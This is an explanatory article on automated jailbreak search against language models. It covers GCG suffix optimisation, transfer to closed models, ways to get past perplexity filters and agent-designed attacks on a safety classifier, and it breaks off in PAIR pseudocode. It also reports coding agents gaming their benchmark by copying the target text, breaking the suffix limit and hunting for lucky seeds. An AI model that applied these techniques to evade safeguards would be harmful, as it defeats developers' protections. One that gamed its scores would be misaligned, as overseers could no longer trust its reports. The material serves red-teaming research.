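# How automated red-teaming methods for language models differ in delivery, search target and feedback

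## What automated red teaming does, and three ways in which methods differ

Automated red teaming uses a program to search for inputs that make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Such an input is called a jailbreak. The name "red teaming" comes from an older, manual practice, which *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes as a controlled exercise in which people, usually the model's own developers, simulate malicious use to find weaknesses. In the automated version, a program writes the inputs, sends them, checks the replies and tries again without human involvement.

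The model under test is called the target model, and each specific thing it should refuse is called a behaviour. Researchers compile behaviours into test sets to compare results. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a widely used test set with 500 behaviours written as instructions.

Real test sets contain requests for dangerous things, but a harmless example shows equally well how the methods work. A chatbot is instructed to keep the word "heron" secret, and it refuses when a user asks for the word. The behaviour being tested is disclosing the word.

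### Refusal training and the search for its gaps

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Refusal training follows, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model unsafe requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights to make similar refusals more likely. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra 3% of such examples made a Llama model notably safer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

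Both stages train the model on examples, and neither guarantees how it will respond to requests that look unlike them. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, cite GPT-4, which was vulnerable to attacks in low-resource languages, which its safety training had not covered. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, took a jailbreak prompt that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on its successor, whose developers had improved its refusals. With extra text in front, the prompt worked on both versions.

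Developers cannot close such gaps just by training the model to refuse more, because it then starts to refuse harmless requests that share a word with harmful ones. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

So developers look for the failures and can use what they find in training. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) recount in *Tree of Attacks* that experts from a variety of fields wrote prompts by hand to expose the failure modes of early versions of GPT-4, and suggest that automated attacks could supply such prompts instead. Lin and colleagues judge that hand-written attacks tend to be more varied and inventive than automated ones, though automated methods search more systematically. Purpura and colleagues note that human panels are expensive and that crowdworkers often end up writing variations on a few templates. Every new version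 of a model also needs testing again.

### The loop that every method shares

Methods that differ in almost everything else run the same loop. Purpura and colleagues describe it for methods that use language models on both sides. An attacker model (a language model that writes or revises attacks) produces an attack, the target answers, an evaluator examines the exchange, and its assessment goes back to the attacker model, which adapts the attack and tries again. A little notation makes the loop general enough to cover methods without an attacker model. Let *b* be the behaviour and *T* the target model. On attempt *i*:

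- Propose: the search produces a candidate *cᵢ*.
- Deliver: *rᵢ* = *D*(*cᵢ*, *b*, *T*), where *D* is the procedure that puts the candidate in front of the target and *rᵢ* is the response.
- Score: *fᵢ* = *F*(*b*, *cᵢ*, *rᵢ*, *T*), where *fᵢ* is the feedback.
- Update: *cᵢ₊₁* = *U*(*c₁*, *f₁*, …, *cᵢ*, *fᵢ*), where *U* turns past candidates and their feedback into the next candidate.

The final verdict, *vᵢ* = *V*(*b*, *rᵢ*), is computed outside the loop and is 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Researchers use *F* to guide the search and *V* to produce the number they publish.

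In the heron example, suppose *c₁* is a request for a short poem about marsh birds, and the target replies with a poem about egrets. The verdict is 0, since the reply does not disclose the secret word. The feedback depends on the judge, the classifier or language model that scores the response. A yes-or-no judge also returns 0. A judge with a scale from 0 to 5 might return 2, because the reply came close to the subject. A judge that gives written feedback might return a critique saying that the target talks freely about marsh birds but leaves out one obvious species. Each kind of feedback would lead a search to a different *c₂*.

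*F* and *V* can differ in several ways. Zou and colleagues steer their search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), with a loss, a number that falls as one particular agreeing opening becomes more probable. But they count an attack as successful if the response makes a reasonable attempt at the behaviour. In one run, the attack's success on models outside the search rose during the first half of the optimisation, then began to decline while the loss flattened out. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, a judge's score from 1 to 10 determines which prompts go on to the next round, but only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. They also labelled the responses by hand, without seeing the name of the attack method.

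The gap can be as small as a difference in threshold. The search in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) stops early only when a response scores 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, but the main reported success rate counts every behaviour that scored 4 or higher.

In other methods, one component both decides when the search ends and measures the success rate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a classifier called Llama Guard for both purposes in its main experiments. The search stops at the first response that the classifier accepts as a successful jailbreak. If the classifier is wrong, the search stops too early and the published success rate counts the failure as a success.

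A deployed system may also contain a safety filter that inspects messages or replies. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, formally distinguishes this monitor, which is part of what the attack has to get past, from the judge, which measures whether the attack worked. The distinction affects results. When Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested Google's Gemini service by hand in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, an output filter sometimes intervened after the model had already complied. They confirmed those cases through an interface without the filter and recorded them as successes with an asterisk. A red team would count them as failed attacks if it were testing the whole product, but not if it were testing only the model.

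### Access, budget and attack success rate

The information a search can include in *F* depends on its access to the target. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the model's output probabilities. Li and colleagues also count methods that use the network's internal attention scores or hidden states as white-box. With black-box access, the tester sees only the target's text output. GCG needs white-box access, but PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer (Yu and colleagues) and Crescendo (Russinovich and colleagues) do not. A tester can still use a white-box method against a closed model by searching on an open model and trying the resulting attack on the closed one. The attack is said to transfer if it also succeeds there.

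Every search also has a budget, a limit on queries, turns, retries or computation for each behaviour. A query is one call to the target. The usual summary of a method's performance is its attack success rate, or ASR. For a test set of *M* behaviours and a budget of *N* attempts,

ASR = (number of behaviours with *vᵢ* = 1 for at least one *i* ≤ *N*) / *M*.

This formula includes both the verdict and the budget, so an ASR means little without them. A baseline that Yu and colleagues ran before their own search shows the effect of the budget. They tried 77 human-written jailbreak templates with 100 harmful questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best single template succeeded on 20 questions, the best five tried in sequence succeeded on 47, and all 77 succeeded on 54. Allowing more attempts per question nearly tripled the success rate, with the same target and the same set of templates.

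Papers differ just as much in what they count as a successful attack. Yu and colleagues sort responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and count the last two as jailbreaks, so a reply that gives forbidden content with a warning attached is a success. TAP's top score requires a "detailed and fully jailbroken response". Descriptions of GCG's criterion disagree. Zou and colleagues write of a reasonable attempt at the behaviour, with human judgement where necessary, whereas Lin and colleagues describe the same team's criterion as a check for stock phrases of apology. Judgement is needed even when the secret is a single word, "heron", because a program that looks for that string will miss a reply that spells it backwards, and most human readers would say that such a reply reveals the secret.

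### From searchers to three dimensions

Lin and colleagues organise these methods by treating each one as a "searcher", by analogy with an algorithm that moves through the nodes of a graph, and splitting it into three components. The state space is the set of things the method can try. In the methods they survey, these are either prompts or suffixes, which are strings that the tester appends to a request. The search goal is what the method is designed to achieve. A direct goal is a response that a classifier or a language model identifies as harmful. A proxy goal, such as a response that opens by agreeing to the request, is easier to pursue and tends to accompany a harmful response. The search operation is how the method moves from one state to the next, for example by gradient-guided token swaps, a genetic algorithm or rewriting by a language model.

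This framing is useful because it treats the components as interchangeable. Someone could keep GCG's operation but replace its goal of making the model open its reply by agreeing. Lin and colleagues suggest alternatives such as a reply in cipher. The framing also shows a trade-off between proxy goals, which shrink the space and speed up the search, and direct goals, which expose the search to whatever biases the classifier learned in training.

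However, Lin and colleagues' framing is incomplete for comparing current methods. Its state space covers prompts and suffixes but not conversations, and none of its three components records how a candidate reaches the target. It also treats feedback inconsistently. For PAIR and TAP, it lists a language model as evaluator, which is the feedback. For GPTFuzzer, it lists context switching, which is a style of attack, although a trained classifier guides that search. Dividing methods by delivery mode (*D*), search target (*c*) and feedback signal (*f*) addresses both problems.

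Delivery mode is how an attack reaches the target. The mode depends on what is in the target's context when it writes the response that the judge will score. If the context holds one user message and no earlier replies, the attack is a single message. If it holds earlier replies that the target wrote, the attack is a live conversation, and each turn (one user message and the reply to it) takes one query. If the tester made up the earlier replies, the attack is a scripted conversation, and the whole dialogue goes to the target in one query.

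The search target is the object that the update rule changes from one attempt to the next. It can be a suffix, a whole prompt, a template, a strategy or a conversation. It can differ from the text that the target model receives. For example, GPTFuzzer mutates, stores and reuses templates, but inserts a harmful question into the template before each query.

The feedback signal is the information the search carries from one attempt to the next. It can be a loss value, a graded score, a yes-or-no verdict, a written critique, or some combination of these. What the signal measures and how finely it measures it are separate properties, and both matter.

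The table classifies the main methods on all three dimensions. Besides the methods already named, it includes Sequence of Context, from *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues describe Sequence of Context as a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones work. ContextualJailbreak represents searches over scripted conversations.

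| Method | Delivery mode | Search target | Feedback signal | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single message | A suffix | Loss on an agreeing opening | Swaps tokens in the suffix, with the target's gradients as a guide |
| PAIR | Single message | A whole prompt | The judge's score, the reply, and the attacker model's written assessment | An attacker model rewrites the prompt after each failure |
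| TAP | Single message | A tree of whole prompts | Judge's score from 1 to 10, with the reply | Tries several rewrites at once and prunes the weak ones |
| GPTFuzzer | Single message | A reusable template | Yes-or-no verdict from a trained classifier | Mutates human-written templates and keeps those that work |
| Crescendo (automated) | Live conversation | The conversation, one turn at a time | Assessment of output quality and of refusal | Starts from a harmless question and builds on the target's replies |
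| Sequence of Context | Live conversation | A sequence of context-switching queries | Bandit reward, without a graded harm score | Learns which context-switching queries to use |
| Scripted-conversation search (ContextualJailbreak) | Scripted conversation | A whole invented dialogue | Judge's score from 0 to 5, with a written rationale | An attacker model writes new dialogues in the light of earlier ones and their scores |

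The dimensions are largely independent. For example, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mention a method called ASJA that, like ContextualJailbreak, delivers its attacks through invented dialogue histories but uses a quite different feedback signal. ASJA steers its search by shifts in the model's attention instead of a judge's assessment of the reply.

### Cases that test the definitions

PAIR most often causes confusion over what counts as multi-turn. In its standard setting, it runs 30 parallel streams of up to 3 attempts each, for up to 90 queries to the target per behaviour. Its designers describe it as a back-and-forth conversation between two models. Purpura and colleagues accordingly class PAIR and TAP as "iterative" attacks, a type of multi-turn attack, but add that such attacks do not rely on a rich history of interaction with the target. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mark both methods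 as not multi-turn.

The disagreement is over whether to count the attacker's memory or the target's. PAIR's attacker model sees the full record of earlier attempts, but Chao and colleagues write that the target "responds without context or history". A PAIR run against the heron chatbot is therefore as many as 90 separate conversations of one message each, and the delivery mode is a single message. This means PAIR cannot find any failures that appear only after the target has written something compromising in an earlier turn.

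A scripted conversation is the reverse case, with many turns and one query. Suppose a tester writes a dialogue in which a user and the heron chatbot chat about wetlands for five turns, with the chatbot growing more forthcoming each time, and then adds a final question. The chatbot wrote none of the replies attributed to it. The tester sends the full dialogue in one call, and the chatbot answers only the last question. The script has multiple turns, like a Crescendo conversation, but uses one query, like a single GPTFuzzer attempt. A six-turn live conversation uses six queries, so the two methods would rank differently under a query limit than under a turn limit. The script also needs an interface that accepts role-labelled turns from the sender, which a chat window that takes only the user's own messages does not.

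A multi-turn script becomes a single message when it is rewritten to fit in one turn. Yu and colleagues, for example, collected human-written templates for GPTFuzzer and converted the multi-turn ones into single-turn equivalents, so that every attempt would use exactly one query. A dialogue that a tester pastes into one user message is also a single message, because the target receives the invented replies as part of the user's text and not as its own previous turns. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent the same content in both forms to test whether this difference in format changes the outcome.

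A live conversation may follow a plan that doesn't depend on the replies. Russinovich and colleagues mention the Contextual Interaction Attack, which creates all the turns of its dialogue with a single call to a language model. For example, a program might have three questions for the heron chatbot, written beforehand: one about wetlands, one about the birds that live there, and one about the tallest of those birds. It sends them one at a time, and the chatbot answers each. The delivery is live because the chatbot's replies accumulate in its context and can influence what it writes next. But if the second reply is about frogs, the program still sends the third question unchanged. An adaptive method would use that reply to choose the third question.

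In Li and colleagues' formal model, the attacker draws each query from a policy that depends on the objective, the conversation so far and the current strategy. A fixed plan is the special case in which the next query does not depend on the conversation so far. "Live" and "adaptive" are therefore separate properties, and comparing a live method with a single-message method does not by itself show which property produced the effect.

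Adaptive conversations also make it less clear what counts as one attempt. In automated Crescendo, the search uses feedback on each reply to write the next message, so the feedback loop runs once per turn rather than once per conversation. Li and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful at the first turn whose output scores above a threshold, provided that turn is within the turn limit. A tester who abandons a conversation and starts again adds a second, outer loop. A reported number of "attempts" may therefore refer to turns or to whole conversations.

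Some published classifications conflict because they describe different versions of the same method. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, in the comparison table of their Appendix C, list PAIR as using graded feedback. The July 2024 version of the PAIR paper describes a judge that returns only 0 or 1, and an attacker model that writes its own assessment of how each new prompt improves on the last. Each description is correct for some configuration of PAIR. The algorithm in the July 2024 version still lists a threshold among its inputs, which a yes-or-no judge would not need, and Mehrotra and colleagues say that their GPT-4 success metric, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, is the same as PAIR's.

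Crescendo is also described in two ways. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues call it hand-designed, with no search in the loop, in their introduction, but mark it in the table as a search over context with graded feedback. The first description fits the manual technique that Russinovich and colleagues began with, and the second fits Crescendomation, the tool they built to automate it. The table above classifies Crescendomation.

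Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also mark GCG as lacking graded feedback in the same comparison, which seems stranger because its loss is the most finely graded signal of any method here. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target begins its response with a chosen phrase. For the heron chatbot, the phrase might be "Certainly, the secret word is". If a change to the suffix raises the probability of that opening from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss drops from about 6.9 to 4.6, and a further rise to 0.1 lowers it to 2.3. A judge reading the chatbot's most likely reply might see a flat refusal at all three probabilities and score each one zero.

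Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reserve "graded feedback" for a harm signal with several levels, such as a score from 0 to 5, and GCG's loss does not measure harm. The mark is correct by that definition, but it does not indicate how fine the signal is. The loss measures even tiny steps towards the chosen opening, but nothing after it. A suffix that makes the model almost certain to begin with "Certainly, the secret word is" may still lead it to continue with "something I cannot share".

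## Searching for a string of tokens with gradients: GCG

GCG leaves the request unchanged and searches for a suffix to add to it. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the suffix is 20 tokens (words or word fragments) long. It starts as arbitrary filler, and the search replaces one token at a time to make an agreeing reply more likely.

### The agreeing opening

A gradient search minimises a number, which here has to be computed from the target's output probabilities. Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the target more likely to open its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats its content. They expect that a model that has begun to agree will go on to answer. They don't optimise for a complete forbidden answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the tester would have to pick one exact wording that the target might never use. A full answer would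 also tie the suffix to a single request.

The chosen opening should repeat the content of the request. If it were only "Certainly", a suffix could lower the loss by changing the subject, for instance by asking the heron chatbot for a joke. The chatbot would agree without revealing the secret word. The opening "Certainly, the secret word is" makes changing the subject much less useful for lowering the loss.

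Let *x* be the request, *c* the suffix and *y₁*, …, *y_H* the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is

*L*(*c*) = −log *p*(*y₁*, …, *y_H* | *x*, *c*) = −Σₕ log *p*(*yₕ* | *x*, *c*, *y₁*, …, *yₕ₋₁*),

where the sum runs over the *H* tokens of the opening. The tester already knows the opening, so the program can feed it to the target along with the request and the suffix, and read off all these probabilities in one pass. The target doesn't have to write a reply to produce the loss.

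### One update, step by step

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The program computes a gradient for every possible token at every position in the suffix. It represents each position as a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token now in that position and a 0 for every other token. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if one of those numbers rose slightly.
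2. At each position, the program shortlists the *k* tokens with the most negative gradients. Zou and colleagues set *k* to 256.
3. It draws a batch of *B* swaps at random from the shortlists. Each swap changes one token at one position. They set *B* to 512.
4. It runs the target on each altered suffix and computes the true loss.
5. It keeps the altered suffix with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

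In the original GCG experiments, each run lasted 500 rounds. With 20 positions, the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps in total, and each round tests about a tenth of them, so a full run tests 256,000 suffixes. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that a run against two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers need.

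Here is one round on the heron chatbot, with invented numbers. Suppose the suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has three words: "moss", "pond" and "reed". The current suffix is "moss moss", and the chosen opening has a probability of 0.001, which gives a loss of 6.9. With *k* = 2, each shortlist holds "pond" and "reed", so there are four possible swaps. With *B* = 3, the program draws three of them. For simplicity, the gradient for "moss" is 0 at both positions, so the predicted loss after a swap is 6.9 plus the gradient for the new word.

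| New suffix | Gradient of the new word | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| reed moss | −2.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| moss pond | −1.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| pond moss | −1.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| moss reed | −0.4 | 6.5 | Not drawn |

The program keeps "moss pond", which raises the probability of the opening from 0.001 to 0.01. The swap with the best gradient would have lowered that probability. The fourth swap might have been better than "moss pond", but the program never tested it. If all three tested swaps had raised the loss, the published algorithm would still have made the one that raised it least, so the loss can go up between rounds.

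Most of these techniques predate GCG. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests them, but it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while GCG draws its batch from all positions. This change had a large effect when Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings. With the same batch size and number of rounds, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

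### Why the program has to test each swap

The gradient describes how the loss would change if the program blended a little "reed" into a position now filled by "moss". Text can't contain such a blend, so a real swap has to replace "moss" with "reed" completely, and the loss can curve in any direction between the two.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a more specific weakness. Inside the model, each token is a point in a high-dimensional space, called its embedding. If *e* is the embedding of the current token, *e′* that of its replacement and *g* the gradient of the loss at *e*, the predicted change in the loss is

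*g* · (*e′* − *e*) = |*g*| |*e′* − *e*| cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the gradient and the step. A token can therefore rank high just because it is far away, even if the step towards it points well off the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A linear estimate is also least trustworthy over long distances. The remedy in *TAO-Attack* is to filter tokens by direction first and consider the size of the step afterwards.

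Two measurements from neighbouring fields show how rough the gradient's estimate is. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which concerns attacks on search systems, found that the swap the gradient ranked first was truly the best 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used GCG to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a model. Among the shortlisted swaps that helped, those with high gradient ranks were hardly more common than those with low ranks, but the largest improvements clustered near the top. Neither experiment used a refusal-trained target, so the exact figures may not carry over. The results still support GCG's design, which shortlists swaps with a noisy estimate that takes little compute and then chooses among them with an exact test.

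Because shortlisting and testing are separate steps, the shortlist also doesn't need an exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with an estimate from a trained predictor, which avoids the backward pass through the model. It leaves the testing step unchanged.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix that works for one request on one model is of limited use to a red team. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening that agrees to the request. They scale the gradients so that no single request dominates, then use the combined gradients to shortlist token swaps and the combined loss to test them. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which they found more effective than starting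 with the full set. The sum can also include losses from several models if they split text into tokens the same way.

GCG optimised a single suffix over 25 behaviours. On 100 new behaviours, that suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 98% and 35% for AutoPrompt. On the Llama model, it even did better than suffixes optimised for individual behaviours, which succeeded 56% of the time. This is somewhat surprising, since a shared suffix has to work for many behaviours.

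The result that made GCG famous was transfer to closed models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open model, and replayed them on commercial systems with 388 new behaviours. These are the success rates from 2023, in per cent:

| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
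| Request and a plain instruction to open by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a suffix from Vicuna (best of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Request and a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Several suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row contains the figures people usually quote, which allow several attempts per behaviour. For PaLM 2, the team also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Zou and colleagues caution that the attacks may transfer to GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on images are known to transfer unusually well between models related in this way.

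Later tests found transfer much less reliable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tried suffixes across 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to break even when the search ran directly on them, while models with only supervised fine-tuning were easy to break. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success also varies with the request and the individual suffix. In its tests, suffixes from a more strongly aligned Llama 3.2 model worked better on a less aligned Qwen model than the Qwen model's suffixes did on Llama.

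*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read during a task. Attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, a recent frontier model. A red team without access to a closed model's weights therefore can't conclude much when a GCG string optimised on an open model fails against the closed one, because the closed model may be robust or the open model may be too different from it.

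### Failures that the search reaches and misses

GCG's main strength is that it explores text that no person would think of writing. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared successful attacks with a corpus of a trillion tokens and found that they rely on pairs of adjacent tokens that are rare or absent in ordinary text. Human testers are unlikely to find these pairs by chance. Zou and colleagues did notice that some suffixes contain fragments that read like instructions about how to begin the reply, although the search does not reward readable text.

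GCG never changes the request, so it misses failures that depend on the request's wording. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and nearly all of the reworded requests then worked. Like PAIR, GCG also misses failures that depend on earlier turns.

Another limit is that the loss covers only the opening of the response. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal suffix made two Qwen models comply, but on unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores on the training requests were 0.049 and 0.026, against 0.286 for a Llama model under the same attack. Boreiko and colleagues found that the search quickly made the chosen opening very probable for Gemma-7B, but the model often refused straight after producing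 it. Some later variants of GCG avoid the problem by replacing the fixed opening with a reward from a harm classifier.

These failures count as successes if the test for success is as shallow as the objective. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same GCG attacks in two ways. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the reply was actually harmful. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

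Tan and colleagues also report a success rate of only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o, and conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Their evidence for a size effect is weak, because the three models come from different developers, GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, and the search used a batch size of 100 and ran for 200 rounds, both far below the original settings. Results vary widely even for a single model. On Llama-3.2-1B, Tan and colleagues got 39.9%, while Boreiko and colleagues got 1% using different behaviours, a different judge and a system prompt that told the model to be safe.

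Access to gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack. In the agent tasks of Hofer and colleagues, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, while TAP, which sees only the agent's output, succeeded 45.2% of the time. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation at practical budgets. Their experiments offer some support for using an opening in which the model agrees as the target. For example, optimising for a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to send an email worked better than optimising for the exact tool call that sends it. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had sent the email.

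### Perplexity filters

The strangeness of GCG's suffixes makes them easy to detect. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens *x₁*, …, *x_n*,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*)).

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/30, the text's perplexity is 30. A suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a threshold.

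Ordinary text can hide a suffix from a simple filter that scores the perplexity of the whole message. Suppose a user sends the heron chatbot 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole message has a perplexity of only about 83. A windowed filter can catch the suffix because it scores short stretches separately, and a 10-token window inside the suffix still scores 5,000.

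Jain and colleagues tested both kinds on GCG prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so all of those harmful requests passed the filter. The simple filter let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts on any of five models, and the windowed filter caught them all. But on average, the simple filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered losing one in ten legitimate requests untenable, and they suggested using such a filter to send suspicious messages to further checks.

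An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that passes it. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a weighted perplexity term to GCG's loss. With a weight of 0.1, nearly all prompts passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and any larger weight made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat. They concluded that it is hard for current optimisers to lower both perplexity and GCG's original loss.

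Boreiko and colleagues argue that this result gave a false sense of security. They kept GCG's loss the same but limited its shortlist to swaps that would pass the filter. Their filter scored windows of eight tokens, using a simple model of how often pairs of tokens occur together. It stopped almost all ordinary GCG prompts. But across ten models, the adapted GCG succeeded on 24% of behaviours on average, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG with no filter.

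The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the filters differ in strictness. Boreiko and colleagues chose a threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text. When they tightened it to 95%, the success rate of an adapted attack on Llama-2-7B fell from more than 60% to roughly 25% at best. The attack, PRS, changes a suffix by random trial inside a hand-written template and uses no gradients. A strict filter therefore still offers real protection, but it also rejects more legitimate messages, and does so unevenly across languages. Even at the looser threshold, their filter rejected 0.3% of test requests in English and 69% of the same requests in Finnish.

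### Better gradient attacks from coding agents

Researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG since 2023. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses AI coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to invent new ones. An agent starts with a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a script that scores any method under a fixed limit on computation. It studies the existing methods and results, writes a new optimiser, runs the script, records the score and repeats. One run produced 124 versions and another 189.

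In one set of runs, the agents had to minimise the loss on random sequences of tokens. This score measures only how well a method can force a model to output given text, whether or not the text is harmful. Panfilov and colleagues then used the resulting methods to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, print a fixed word. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on 100% of test cases, while the best earlier method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded on 82%. In separate runs, agents worked directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier, and tried to make it judge dangerous requests benign. Their best method succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

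Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. The agents mostly merged published methods and adjusted those methods' settings. The more original ideas were ways to escape dead ends, such as randomly altering a few tokens when progress stalled. One method changes two tokens at a time for the first 80% of the run and one at a time after that.

The agents did much worse without the library of earlier work. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the training loss on random targets to 0.12, and GPT-5.5 reached 1.06. Without it, their best losses were 2.12 and 6.03. The best published method scored 3.78 before tuning and 1.70 after, so without the library Opus did worse than ordinary tuning of a human design. In these runs, the agents were very good at combining existing ideas but much weaker at replacing them. Panfilov and colleagues note that their set-up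 may be partly responsible, because it scores only complete attacks and gives agents little room to explore half-formed ideas.

Some agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target text into the starting input. In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements around version 95. It then began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each run from the previous best suffix. The training loss dropped sharply, but the gains did not carry over to new targets. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these versions from their main comparisons.

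The gains also vary by model. On new random targets, the two best Claude-designed methods averaged a loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 4.43 for GCG and 3.26 for GCG with tuned settings. But on Llama-2-7B, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than GCG's 4.15 and much worse than tuned GCG's 3.05.

A method with a lower loss in this benchmark does not necessarily jailbreak models more often. Panfilov and colleagues removed PRS's template and prepared starting suffixes for the benchmark, and its average loss was 12.33, far worse than GCG's. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, PRS kept its template and succeeded on 89% of behaviours, compared with 28% for GCG. PRS's advantage in jailbreaking probably comes from the material around the suffix rather than the token search.

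Another limitation of the results on Meta-SecAlign is that Panfilov and colleagues sent the suffixes as tokens without checking that the equivalent text would split back into the same tokens. Someone who pasted the text into a chat window might therefore send the model a different sequence. Hofer and colleagues avoided this by rejecting any swap if the resulting tokens changed when converted to text and back.

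The methods that agents designed in *Claudini* still need the target's gradients, so the paper is most relevant to testers who hold the weights, such as a developer checking a new defence. Other projects have agents search over black-box attack programs. Panfilov and colleagues propose that a defence should at least withstand attacks that agents have designed against it, and that anyone who presents a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older ones. Their results support the second proposal, since tuning alone cut the loss of the best published method by more than half.

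## Rewriting a whole prompt with an attacker model: PAIR and TAP

PAIR and TAP search for prompts that a person could have written. They use an attacker model to rewrite the whole request, rather than adding a suffix as GCG does.

### How PAIR works

The attacker model's system prompt describes its role, the behaviour it should elicit and the format of its answers, and gives a few examples of possible approaches. On each attempt, the attacker writes a critique of the previous attempt and then a new prompt. The program sends only the new prompt to the target, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's history, and the attacker tries again.

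```
PAIR(behaviour, streams, length)
  for each stream, in parallel:
    history = empty
    repeat up to length times:
      critique, prompt = Attacker(behaviour, history)
      reply = Target(prompt)        # no earlier attempts in its context
      score = Judge(behaviour, prompt, reply)
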